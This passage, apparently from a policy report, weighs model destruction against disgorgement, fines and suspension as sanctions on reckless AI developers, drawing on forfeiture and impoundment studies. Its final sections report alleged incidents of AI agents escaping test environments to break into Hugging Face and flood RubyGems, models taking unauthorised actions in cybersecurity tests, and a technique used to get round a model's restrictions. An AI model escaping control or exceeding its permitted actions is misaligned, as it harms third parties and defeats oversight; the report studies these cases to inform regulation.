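This is the strongest result in favour of forfeiture. But the sharing rule changed how much police gained from a seizure, not how much the offender lost. A drug dealer whose car was worth $10,000 lost $10,000 whoever received the money. If the rule reduced crime, it was probably by giving police a reason to make more seizures and arrests, or the money to pay for them. That would have raised p without changing S. Other changes in the 1980s may also have contributed, such as the spread of crack cocaine, which reached different states at different times.

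Other evidence confirms that police respond to forfeiture revenue. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) compares arrests across 36 states with different rules on who keeps forfeited property. When local governments ran deficits, police who could more easily keep the revenue arrested more Black and Hispanic people for drug offences, prostitution and driving under the influence, and seized more property. Arrests of white people rose in the same way for prostitution, but not for drugs or driving under the influence. An agency that profits from a sanction may therefore use it more often, but choose targets by expected revenue rather than harm.

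An agency that destroys a model receives no money, so it has no financial reason to pick the wrong target. But it also lacks the financial motive that may have reduced crime after 1984. In *Fighting Crime or Raising Revenue*, Kelly (2019) quotes the head of a South Carolina sheriffs' association, who asked "what is the incentive to go out and make a special effort?" if officers could not share the proceeds. A regulator might likewise have too little incentive to spend years in litigation against a leading developer.

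### Whether the proceeds help to fight crime

Supporters of forfeiture also argue that the proceeds help police catch other criminals. The economist Brian Kelly tested this argument in two studies for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against civil forfeiture. The 2019 study combined more than a decade of data from the federal sharing programme with local figures on crime, drug use and unemployment. Police who received more money did not solve more crimes, and drug use did not fall. But when local unemployment rose by one percentage point, seizures rose by nine percentage points, which suggests that police used forfeiture to fill budget gaps.

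*Does Forfeiture Work* (Kelly, 2021) used more detailed records from Arizona, Hawaii, Iowa, Michigan and Minnesota to follow several hundred police agencies from 2005 to 2013. It compared each agency's forfeiture income with the share of reported crimes the agency solved the next year. Agencies received an average of $1,275 per officer a year. An extra $1,000 per officer made no significant difference to the share of all crimes solved. With that extra money, police solved about two more of every thousand reported property crimes, a result that was only weakly significant, and seven fewer of every thousand reported violent crimes. Kelly suggests that officers may have moved from violent crime to drug cases. Forfeiture income also had no detectable link with four survey measures of drug use.

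Kelly had to leave out many agencies in Iowa and Minnesota because their records were incomplete, and the data did not separate civil forfeitures from those that followed a conviction. A bigger problem is that the share of crimes solved is a poor measure of deterrence. If forfeiture frightened half of all burglars into stopping, police might still solve the same share of the remaining burglaries. Drug use is a better measure, but if a dealer quits for fear of losing a car, the customers may buy from another dealer.

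The amounts forfeited were also small. Kelly cites research on 21 states, where the median cash forfeiture averaged $1,276. A large drug business could treat losses of that size as an ordinary expense, so these studies are weak evidence of how a company would respond to the threat of losing $7 billion.

### New Mexico after abolition

In July 2015 New Mexico abolished civil forfeiture. Police had previously kept all forfeiture proceeds, but the reform sent the money to the state's general fund. It also stopped police from handing property worth less than $50,000 to the federal government for a share of the proceeds. Police and prosecutors had warned that the reform would endanger the public.

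McDonald, Weeks and Carpenter (2024), in *Does Civil Forfeiture Fight Crime?*, examined nine years of monthly crime rates and found that crime in New Mexico did not worsen compared with other states after the state ended civil forfeiture. The Institute for Justice's summary of the study, *New Mexico Ended Civil Forfeiture* (2024), reports that arrest rates and police numbers did not change relative to neighbouring states either. Both should have fallen if police had depended on forfeiture money to do their jobs.

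The Institute for Justice's *Eliminating Civil Forfeiture Does Not Increase Crime* describes an earlier version of the research, which compared counties in New Mexico, Colorado and Texas. That version allowed for differences in population, unemployment and the number of police officers. The only significant change was a slight fall in New Mexico's arrests for selling drugs, in one comparison of counties along the state borders. With so many comparisons, this could easily be chance.

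The underlying figures were noisy, however. The Institute for Justice's *New Mexico Crime Analysis Methods* reports that the average monthly offence rate across New Mexico's counties rose 16 per cent after the reform, from 2.72 to 3.15 per 1,000 people, while the rate in Texas fell from 2.38 to 2.12. The spread of New Mexico's figures also grew nearly eightfold, so a few extreme values may have caused much of the rise. The researchers used logarithms, which reduce the influence of extreme values, and found no significant difference. They could still have missed a modest effect, because they had only one reformed state to study and had to estimate some missing data.

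New Mexico also kept criminal forfeiture, so a convicted drug dealer could still lose a car or a house. Because the reform ended only forfeiture without a conviction, its results suggest that such forfeiture adds little deterrence. They don't show how much forfeiture after a conviction deters.

Mistaken seizures may be one reason the easier procedure adds so little, because a law that takes property from people who have done nothing wrong gives them less reason to obey it. Kelly describes a nursing student in Detroit who gave a homeless former boyfriend a lift to his mother's house in January 2019. Police stopped them, found no drugs and arrested nobody, but seized her car. She missed a 20-day deadline to contest the seizure and lost the car. She bought another, and police seized that one in June.

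### Drivers who lost a car and drivers who might have

In January 1995 California police gained the power to impound a car for 30 days if its driver had a suspended licence or none. Another new law let courts permanently take a car from a repeat offender who owned it, but officials seldom used that power. David DeYoung, a researcher at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, separately studied drivers who had lost a car and drivers who only faced the threat of losing one.

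*An Evaluation of the Specific Deterrent Effect of Vehicle Impoundment* (DeYoung, 1997) compared drivers whose cars police impounded in 1995 with drivers who had committed the same offences in 1994, before the impoundment law took effect. It covered 12,724 drivers in Riverside, San Diego, Stockton and Santa Barbara. The table shows how much lower the impounded drivers' rates were over the following year.

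| | First offenders | Repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions for driving while suspended or unlicensed | 23.8% lower | 34.2% lower |
| All traffic convictions | 18.1% lower | 22.3% lower |
| Crashes | 24.7% lower | 37.6% lower |

Some of these drivers behaved better for a month because they had no car. But 30 days is about 8 per cent of a year, so the month without a car would explain only about a third of the 23.8 per cent difference, unless many drivers never reclaimed their cars. DeYoung could not assign drivers to the two groups at random, the groups came from different years, and the statistical adjustments may not have removed every other difference between them. Even so, the results suggest that losing a car made many drivers more careful after they got it back.

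The threat alone did much less. *An Evaluation of the General Deterrent Effect of Vehicle Impoundment* (DeYoung, 1998) identified more than 2.5 million Californians who had a suspended or revoked licence at some time between 1992 and 1996. Their crash rate fell by 13.6 per cent when the new laws took effect, but it also fell by 8.3 per cent in a random sample of other drivers, who had nothing to fear from the laws. After DeYoung allowed for this, the remaining drop was only marginally significant, and it soon faded. DeYoung found no compelling evidence that the threat deterred drivers in general.

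The laws may have had little chance to work by then, because many police forces did not start impounding cars immediately and the study covered only two years after the change. The penalty could also deter only drivers who had heard of it, and the Oregon Knowledge Bank's *DWI and Vehicle Action Programs*, a review of similar laws, notes that studies of general deterrence include little information about how well governments publicised those laws.

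According to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, after Ontario introduced seven-day vehicle impoundment for drink-drivers in 2010, reoffending in the three months after they regained their licences fell by 29 per cent. But two other studies found that Canadian impoundment programmes did not reduce alcohol-related crashes or deaths among drivers in general.

A low chance of getting caught could explain both sets of results. A driver with a suspended licence looks like any other driver, and DeYoung cites research suggesting that as many as 75 per cent continue to drive. If such a driver owns a car worth $1,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of losing it in a year, the expected loss is $50, which is little to pay for a year of driving to work. A driver whom police have already caught may think the chance is much higher.

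DeYoung also describes an evaluation of a programme in Portland, Oregon, where police seized cars and sometimes kept them permanently. Drivers whose cars police seized reoffended about half as often as other drivers, and permanent loss of the car had no effect beyond that of a brief seizure. This fits the view that certainty matters more than severity, but another possible explanation is that some owners lose as much from a temporary seizure as from a permanent one. The Detroit student, for example, would have had to pay $1,800 to recover her second car, almost twice what it had cost her, plus towing and storage fees.

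Minnesota's experience shows that whether a sanction is used can depend on who applies it. In 1988 the state told courts to confiscate and destroy the number plates of repeat drink-drivers, but the courts largely failed to do so. The state then let police officers enforce the law themselves. DeYoung reports that enforcement increased markedly and that an evaluation found the law significantly reduced reoffending. If only courts could order models destroyed, that power might also go unused.

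### Boats, coca plants and websites

Fishing boats are much harder to replace than old cars. In late 2014 Indonesia began publicly sinking foreign boats caught fishing illegally, and it sank hundreds over the next few years. Using satellite data, Cabral and colleagues found in *Rapid and Lasting Gains from Solving Illegal Fishing* (2018) that foreign fishing then fell by more than 90 per cent and total fishing by at least 25 per cent.

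The sinkings were only part of Indonesia's campaign. At about the same time, the government stopped foreign-built boats from fishing, even if they had licences, and banned the transfer of catches between ships at sea. Cabral and colleagues measured the combined effect of these measures. Their result shows that a government can drive out offenders with valuable equipment when it acts forcefully, but not how many would have left because of the sinkings alone. Some foreign crews may also have moved to other countries' waters.

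Colombia's government destroyed coca crops on a huge scale by spraying herbicide from aircraft. It sprayed where farmers grew the most coca, so comparing sprayed and unsprayed areas is misleading. Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo avoided this problem in *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets* (2017). In 2006 Colombia promised Ecuador that it would not spray within 10 kilometres of their border, and the researchers compared land on either side of the edge of that zone. They estimated that spraying one more hectare reduced coca cultivation by only 0.022 to 0.03 hectares, which means the government would have to spray between 33 and 45 hectares to eliminate one hectare of coca.

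Even this small effect may be an overestimate. If farmers responded by moving their crops into the protected strip, the difference between the two sides would grow without any change in the total amount of coca. But a result from one border region may not apply to the whole country.

*Estimating the Causal Effect of Forced Eradication on Coca Cultivation in Colombian Municipalities* (Reyes, 2014) reported an even less favourable result: more eradication led to more coca. The study used municipalities' distance from eradication bases to separate the effect of eradication from the government's choice of targets. This method works only if distance from a base affects coca growing solely through eradication, which is doubtful because remote areas differ from accessible ones in many respects. Farmers who expect to lose part of their crop may plant extra to compensate. Despite the doubt about the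 method, both studies suggest that farmers treated destruction as an expected loss and kept growing coca.

Websites are even cheaper to replace. Booter sites sell attacks that overwhelm a victim's internet connection, often for a few tens of dollars a month. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier and colleagues studied police action against these sites, using five years of attack measurements and the sites' own usage figures. When police took down a single site, attacks fell significantly but soon recovered. In December 2018 the FBI took down 15 sites at once, alongside arrests. Attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks, and the market remained less competitive afterwards.

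Attacks may have fallen because customers needed time to find another site, not because operators were afraid. Collier and colleagues had no group of countries untouched by the FBI operation, so they compared attacks with the number expected from earlier trends. They also found that highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect. British police had more success with a cheap campaign of search advertisements, which warned young people looking for booter sites that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones continued to rise.

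### Whether replacement cost explains the results

The table compares the four cases. Its entries for replacement cost and the chance of loss are rough judgements, since none of the studies measured both.

| Asset | Cost of replacing it | Chance of losing it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended drivers' cars in California | Low for an old car | Low | Little or no lasting effect on drivers in general |
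| Foreign fishing boats in Indonesia | High | High | Foreign fishing fell by more than 90% |
| Coca plants in Colombia | Low | High in sprayed areas | At most 0.03 hectares less coca per hectare sprayed |
| Booter sites | Very low | Low, except during large operations | Attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks |

The results broadly fit the prediction that deterrence increases with both replacement cost and certainty. Boats and coca are the most useful comparison, because both governments destroyed property on a large scale. Boat owners stood to lose an expensive asset and largely stayed away, while coca farmers could replant and mostly did. Destruction therefore seems to deter very little when it is likely but easy to reverse.

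But four cases can't settle the question, especially since the offenders differed in other ways. The owner of a foreign boat can fish somewhere else, whereas a coca farmer may have no other crop that pays as well. The farmer's gain from breaking the law, G in the inequality, may therefore have been larger relative to the loss. Indonesia also did much more than sink boats. The comparison would be stronger if the same government had destroyed cheap and expensive boats with equal certainty, and researchers had measured how the owners of each responded.

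A leading developer that could rebuild its model in four months would be more like the coca farmer than the boat owner. It might prepare for the loss by keeping good records and reserving chips, as farmers may plant extra coca. An order that also covered successor models would bring the developer closer to the boat owner.

### How far the comparison carries

California had about a million suspended drivers at any time, and police had no easy way to recognise them. The leading AI developers are few enough for an agency to inspect each one regularly, and they all have good lawyers. A developer also has far more to lose than the owner of a $1,000 car. Impoundment had only a weak effect on drivers in general, but for these reasons a credible threat of model destruction could probably deter developers more.

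The small number of developers is also a disadvantage. Impoundment worked best on drivers who had already lost a car, and a government can impound thousands of cars a year. It might destroy one leading model in a decade, if any. Other developers would then have to learn from a single example, and the company whose model was destroyed might already have caused a disaster far more deadly than a typical driving offence.

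Most forfeited property also can't be copied the way a model can. Observers can confirm that a boat has been sunk, and its owner can't restore it from a file. Booter operators are the closest comparison, because police who seize a web address may leave them with the software and skills to open another site. Their quick recovery suggests that developers who keep hidden copies or derivative models could recover quickly too. The comparison fits less well for a developer that complies fully, because training a replacement takes far more money and equipment than opening a website.

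The offences differ even more than the assets. A police officer can check in minutes whether a driver has a valid licence, and it is easy to tell whether a field contains coca, but a court might need years to decide whether a developer was reckless. The evidence from cars and boats therefore supports a threat against clear breaches more than one against recklessness in general. A law could gain some of that clarity by making particular acts grounds for destruction, such as running a dangerous test without the required approval or continuing one after an order to stop. It would miss reckless developers who obeyed those rules, but an inspector could establish a breach without proving what anyone was thinking.

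## What the record of disgorgement shows

Unlike forfeiture, disgorgement would let a reckless developer keep its model and take only what it had gained by cutting corners. US courts have ordered disgorgement in thousands of cases, often at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. If taking back the profit were enough to deter developers, courts would have little need to order models destroyed.

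### How courts measure the profit

A court first works out "the profits attributable to the violation", as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Decides SEC May Obtain Disgorgement Without Showing Investor Loss* describes them, and then subtracts legitimate expenses. The defendant must give up the rest. Suppose a developer releases a model four months early and takes in $3.6 billion from it in those months. If serving the customers costs $1 billion and an older model would have earned $0.6 billion anyway, the developer would have to give up the remaining $2 billion.

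The rule about expenses comes from *Liu v. SEC* (2020). Charles Liu and Xin Wang raised nearly $27 million from foreign investors for a cancer-treatment centre they never built. A lower court ordered them to repay almost all of it, without subtracting what they had spent. The Supreme Court held that disgorgement may not exceed a wrongdoer's net profits, and that courts must generally award it for the benefit of victims. But a court can refuse to subtract expenses that are really part of the wrongful gain, such as large salaries wrongdoers pay themselves.

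This rule could help AI developers, because many of them, including Anthropic, lose money after paying for research. If a court subtracted all of a developer's research spending, it might find no profit to take. A court would more likely subtract only the cost of serving the extra customers, since the developer would have paid its researchers anyway. But the two sides could easily disagree by billions of dollars about how much to subtract.

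A 1980 Supreme Court case suggests that a court could also take much more than the extra profit from an early release. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a memoir without submitting it for the review that his contract required. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. *Disgorgement & Destruction* (Roberts, 2026) recounts that the Court still awarded the government the royalties, without explaining how to separate any part that Snepp had rightfully earned.

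A developer that skips a required safety review is in a position similar to Snepp's, because it sells its model without permission even if the model is harmless. It might lose all its profit from the release under the reasoning in Snepp's case. But the Court relied on the special duty of trust that Snepp owed the CIA, and a developer owes the public no such duty.

### Old profits and victims who lost no money

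In *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the Supreme Court held that disgorgement was a penalty and therefore had a five-year time limit. A lower court had ordered an investment adviser to hand over $34.9 million he took from funds he managed, including $29.9 million he took more than five years before the SEC sued. The Supreme Court reasoned that the SEC was enforcing a public law and trying to deter others, and did not always pass the money to victims. By 2019 the SEC estimated that the ruling had made it give up about $1.1 billion. Congress later extended the limit to ten years for violations that require proof of a guilty state of mind.

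Even five years is a long time in AI. A three-year-old model may be almost worthless, but the profit it earned three years ago still appears in the developer's accounts. Slow litigation therefore weakens disgorgement much less than it weakens destruction.

In *Sripetch v. SEC*, decided on 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court removed another obstacle to disgorgement. Ongkaruck Sripetch and his associates promoted the shares of at least 20 small companies and sold them before the price fell. Sripetch argued that he could keep the profits unless the SEC proved that investors had lost money. The Court unanimously disagreed (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*). It held that courts have traditionally taken unjust profits without requiring proof of financial loss.

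That reasoning could help an agency act after a near miss, when a developer has gained from a reckless test but nobody can show a large loss. But Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that Sripetch did not dispute that he had invaded his victims' legally protected interests. Hugging Face could claim that OpenAI's agents invaded its interests when they broke into its computers. If a dangerous test stayed inside the developer's own network, it would be hard to name anyone whose interests the developer had invaded.

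The decision also interprets securities law, so it would guide courts in an AI case without binding them. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Supreme Court Confirms SEC Can Obtain Disgorgement Without Proving Investor Loss*, Justice Clarence Thomas questioned whether defendants now have a right to a jury in such cases. If they do, disgorgement may become slower and more expensive to obtain.

### Why the FTC may still order deletion

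The FTC lost most of its power to seek disgorgement in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). It had won $1.27 billion from the payday lender Scott Tucker, whose companies misled borrowers about the cost of loans. The agency had relied on a law that let courts grant a "permanent injunction". The Supreme Court unanimously held that under this law a court could order a company to stop a practice but not to repay past gains.

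Model deletion may still be allowed, as Wilf-Townsend argues, because it takes no money and governs only future conduct. This argument is strong when a model was built on unlawful data, since the company exploits the data every time it uses the model. It is weaker when a developer ran a reckless test and has since stopped. If the model is now safe to use, deleting it would only punish the developer for past conduct, so the FTC would have to show that the model was still dangerous.

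In *Kokesh*, the Supreme Court treated disgorgement as a penalty partly because the SEC used it to deter. If the FTC openly used deletion for the same reason, a court might decide that deletion was also a penalty and that the FTC's power to seek injunctions did not cover it. In the Jotwell review, Kaminski writes that Commissioners Chopra and Slaughter seem to have promoted deletion within the FTC "as deterrence", and suspects that they were building a replacement for the powers the agency was losing. A developer fighting a deletion order could quote the commissioners in court if the FTC argued that the order was only meant to prevent future harm.

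### Why taking back the gain deters too little

Suppose a firm gains $100 million by breaking the law and has a one-in-four chance of having to give it back. On average, it keeps $75 million. To cancel the expected gain, a court would have to take the $100 million profit plus a $300 million penalty.

If the firm's gain is G, its chance of having to pay is p and the court takes m times the gain, the firm expects to keep

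G × (1 − p × m)

This falls to zero when m = 1 ÷ p. Disgorgement sets m at 1, so the firm profits on average unless it is certain to pay. *Economic Analysis of the Removal of Illegal Gains* (Bowles, Faure and Garoupa, 2000) therefore studies removing gains in combination with a fine.

Delay helps the firm too, because it can invest the money in the meantime. At 10 per cent a year, $100 million grows to $146 million in four years. Courts usually add interest, but at 7 per cent the firm would owe only $131 million. It would keep $15 million even if it had known from the start that it would have to pay.

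Courts can also mismeasure the gain. In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim or the Gain to the Injurer?* (1994), Polinsky and Shavell show that small errors have much worse consequences when liability is based on the gain. Suppose a test is worth $20 million to a developer and would cause $500 million of harm. If the court underestimates the gain by 5 per cent, the developer pays $19 million and keeps $1 million, so it runs the test. If liability is instead based on the harm, and the court underestimates that by 5 per cent, the developer would have to pay $475 million, so it has no reason to run the test.

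Charging AI developers for the harm they cause has its own problems, because a developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe and a near miss may cause little harm to charge for. Disgorgement requires a developer to give up money it has received, although it may have spent that money on chips by the time it loses the case.

### What the SEC orders and what it can collect

The Daily Record's *Supreme Court backs SEC in fight over 'disgorgement' power* (2026) reports that the SEC obtained $6.1 billion through disgorgement under President Biden, but the SEC's annual enforcement results show that this was the figure for the 2024 financial year alone. The table shows how much the SEC won through court orders and settlements in four years, and how much it returned to investors in those years.

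| Financial year | Disgorgement and interest | Civil penalties | Returned to investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.4 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2022 | $2.2 billion | $4.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2023 | $3.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2024 | $6.1 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.3 billion |

Over the four years, the SEC won $14.1 billion in disgorgement and interest and $9.3 billion in penalties, or about $1.66 for each dollar of illegal profit. That would cancel the average gain only if the SEC caught about 60 per cent of violations. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2023) estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected. At that rate, firms would expect to keep about 45 per cent of their illegal profit.

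This rough calculation makes the SEC look more effective than it is, because many of the penalties were for poor record-keeping rather than for frauds that made a profit. But it leaves out the customers and investors that a firm may lose when a fraud becomes public, and the prison sentences that individuals may face. In Sripetch's case, the SEC said the schemes made $6.6 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Bolsters SEC's Power to Recoup Illegal Gains* (2026), and the lower court ordered him to repay over $3 million. He also received 21 months in prison for selling unregistered securities, which probably deters other people more than the repayment does.

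The last column is not a collection rate, since the SEC sends some money to the Treasury and often pays investors years after an order. But an order can far exceed what a defendant is able to pay. About two-thirds of the disgorgement and interest for 2024 came from one case, against the cryptocurrency company Terraform Labs. Its TerraUSD coin collapsed in May 2022. In April 2024, a jury found the company and its founder, Do Kwon, liable for fraud, which led to a judgment of about $4.5 billion.

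Terraform had filed for bankruptcy three months before the verdict. The SEC agreed to wait until the company had paid its other creditors, and Terraform expected to pay between $184.5 million and $442.2 million to people who had lost money on its coins. The SEC was therefore likely to collect little or nothing from its largest order of the year. Terraform's owners had already lost nearly everything they could lose, so the size of the judgment could hardly have influenced them.

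Large companies that can afford to pay sometimes offend again. In 2011 *The New York Times* examined 15 years of SEC settlements and found 51 cases in which 19 Wall Street firms had broken anti-fraud laws after promising not to. These firms do a great deal of business, and nobody knows how often they would have offended without the settlements. Still, some of them seem to have treated settlements as an ordinary cost of business.

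There is better evidence that more intensive SEC enforcement deters insider trading. *The Deterrent Effect of the SEC's Enforcement Intensity on Illegal Insider Trading* (Diane Del Guercio, Elizabeth Odders-White and Mark Ready, 2017) examined how much share prices moved before companies announced important news. Large early movements suggest that insiders are trading on secret information. These movements were smaller when the SEC devoted more resources to enforcement. The study does not separate the effect of disgorgement from the effects of fines and prison, but its result fits the finding from criminology that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity.

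### When destruction takes more than the gain, or less

Destroying a model can take far more from a developer than it gained from its wrongdoing, as when it loses the whole model over one unlawfully used document. Wilf-Townsend would have courts weigh how much of the model's value came from the wrongdoing, but Kaminski objects that courts would then face the same difficult valuations that deletion was supposed to avoid.

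Destroying a model can also take too little from its developer. If the order comes after the model has earned back its cost, the developer keeps the profit from its shortcut.

A court could avoid that result by ordering both remedies, since disgorgement takes past profit and destruction takes future profit. The threat would then deter if

p × (G + S) > G

With a $2 billion gain and a twelve-month rebuild that costs $7 billion, p would have to exceed 0.22 under both remedies, compared with 0.29 under destruction alone. The difference is much larger in the example based on Anthropic's accounts, where the gain was $8 billion and a four-month rebuild cost $8.3 billion. There, p would have to exceed 0.49 under both remedies, compared with 0.96 under destruction alone. Even 0.49 is far above any realistic estimate for a leading American developer.

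### California's case against OpenAI

California is now seeking disgorgement from a developer over a dangerous test. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), and the intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets.

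The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment". It claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that the testing is a public nuisance, which means an interference with rights that the whole community shares.

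The state also cites earlier incidents as evidence of what OpenAI knew. It alleges that in May and June OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public code library, and made about 17,000 edits to a website called DseWiki. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for several days in May. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Only ignoring the signs would suggest recklessness, but the state may not need to prove which OpenAI did, because the Unfair Competition Law does not require proof that a company knew it was breaking the law.

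No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California wants a court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly and surrender its profits from the violations. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Xinhua, Boone and EconoTimes do not list deleting a model among the remedies.

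A judge could perhaps order deletion as part of "abatement", which means removing a nuisance, or as "other equitable relief". But the complaint attributes the danger to how OpenAI tests and monitors its models, so safer testing would be the natural remedy. According to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a coalition of other states also demanded that OpenAI halt the tests that led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly.

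The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. The two defendants would pay $400,000 in total if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, and $88 million if each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face did.

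Counting misleading statements could produce a larger figure. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million of them and counted each user as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant, although judges can set a much lower amount.

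### What an unreleased model earned

It is much harder to say what profit OpenAI made from the test. According to the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), the test used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI described as "even more capable". The unreleased model had no sales, and GPT-5.6 Sol's revenue came from paying users rather than from the attack on Hugging Face.

California could try to recover what OpenAI saved by testing cheaply, because avoiding an expense enriches a company. If a properly sealed test environment with constant monitoring would have cost $30 million more, the state could seek that amount. It could also claim that safer testing would have delayed OpenAI's next release. If the delay would have been two weeks and the new model earned an extra $0.5 billion a month, OpenAI gained about another $250 million by avoiding it. OpenAI would reply that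 it could have built the better environment without delaying anything, and only its engineers may know whether that is true.

The claim that OpenAI misled the public is easier to connect to its sales. If a million Californians each paid $20 a month for a year, and one in ten would have cancelled had they known how OpenAI ran its tests, the company received $24 million it would not otherwise have received. It could deduct the cost of serving those customers. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, also seeks disgorgement. It should face fewer problems of this kind because it concerns ChatGPT, a product with paying customers (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

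Destruction could therefore cost a developer much more than disgorgement if it recklessly tests an unreleased model. Suppose a court had made OpenAI delete the unreleased model immediately after the attack. If retraining it cost $1 billion and postponed four months of profit at $0.5 billion a month, OpenAI would have lost $3 billion, even though the model had not yet earned anything. But California sued four months after the attack, and a trial and appeals could take years. By then OpenAI will probably have replaced both models, so deleting them would cost it almost nothing.

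## Whether other sanctions would deter more

A court or agency could fine the developer, suspend its current model, limit its computing power or punish its executives instead of ordering a model destroyed. The table compares these sanctions for the developer that gained $2 billion by releasing a model four months early, earns $0.5 billion a month from it and would need twelve months and $1 billion to rebuild it. The values of p are rough judgements about the United States.

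| Sanction | Chance of use (p) | Loss (S) | Speed | Cost to the public | If the court was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Very low | $7 billion, falling as the model ages | Years | Wasted retraining; customers lose the model | The model is gone |
| Fine | Moderate | Whatever the law allows and the developer can pay | Years, but delay barely reduces the loss | Almost none | The state refunds the money |
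| Suspension | Moderate | $0.5 billion a month | Days | Customers lose the model for a time | The model returns, but not the lost income |
| Ban as long as the unfair lead | Low | $2 billion | Months | Customers lose the model for four months | The model returns, but not the lost income |
| Limits on computing power | Low | Depends on the delay to later models | Days, if suppliers obey | Slower research, including on safety | The chips return, but not the lost time |
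| Personal liability | Low | An executive's money, career or liberty | Years | Trials and prisons | The state can refund a fine but not years in prison |

### Fines

As long as the developer can pay, a $7 billion fine deters as well as a destruction order that costs it $7 billion, and avoids the waste of retraining. US tax law makes the fine slightly harsher, because a company can deduct the cost of retraining but generally can't deduct a fine.

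A fine can also exceed any loss that destruction would cause. In the example based on Anthropic's accounts, a destruction order would cost the company $8.3 billion and the shortcut would be worth $8 billion, so the order would deter only if it were almost certain. If the chance of punishment were 30 per cent, a $27 billion fine would deter, and Anthropic had more than five times that much in cash, short-term investments and available credit. But if the chance were 1 per cent, the fine would have to exceed $800 billion. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May.

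A developer would probably challenge a $27 billion fine under the US Constitution's ban on excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government take $357,144 from a traveller who had failed to declare it, because the amount was grossly disproportionate to the offence.

AI laws set much lower limits on fines anyway. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the EU AI Act's maximum of 3 per cent of yearly turnover would be about $2 billion, a quarter of the $8 billion gain. Regulators don't always impose the maximum. In 2023 Ireland's data regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, then the largest fine under EU privacy law, but this was about 1 per cent of Meta's yearly revenue and the law allowed 4 per cent. A cap tied to training cost, as in SB 1047, can be even less suitable, because a model that is cheap to train may still earn billions.

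### Suspension and the June 2026 withdrawal

A suspension would have to last fourteen months to cost the developer as much as destruction. The developer would avoid spending $1 billion on retraining, but customers would go without the model for two months longer than if it were destroyed. The main advantage of a suspension is that officials can act before they have proved their whole case, since a wrongly suspended developer loses some income but keeps its model. The developer can also end the suspension sooner by removing the danger.

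Few laws provide for suspension, although the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would. Of the forty AI laws and policies Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None fully explains when the system may restart. Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them.

The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how fast a suspension can work. Officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to the models, and it withdrew both within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access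 to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the reasons for the order.

Anthropic then added a filter to block a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised to give the US government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, to report serious ways around its safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

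Those promises did not extend to other governments. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported 17 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 during cybersecurity tests.

The withdrawal seems to have cost Anthropic little. Its revenue kept growing, and *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reports that it made an adjusted operating profit in the quarter that included the withdrawal. But customers had only had three days to start relying on the two models.

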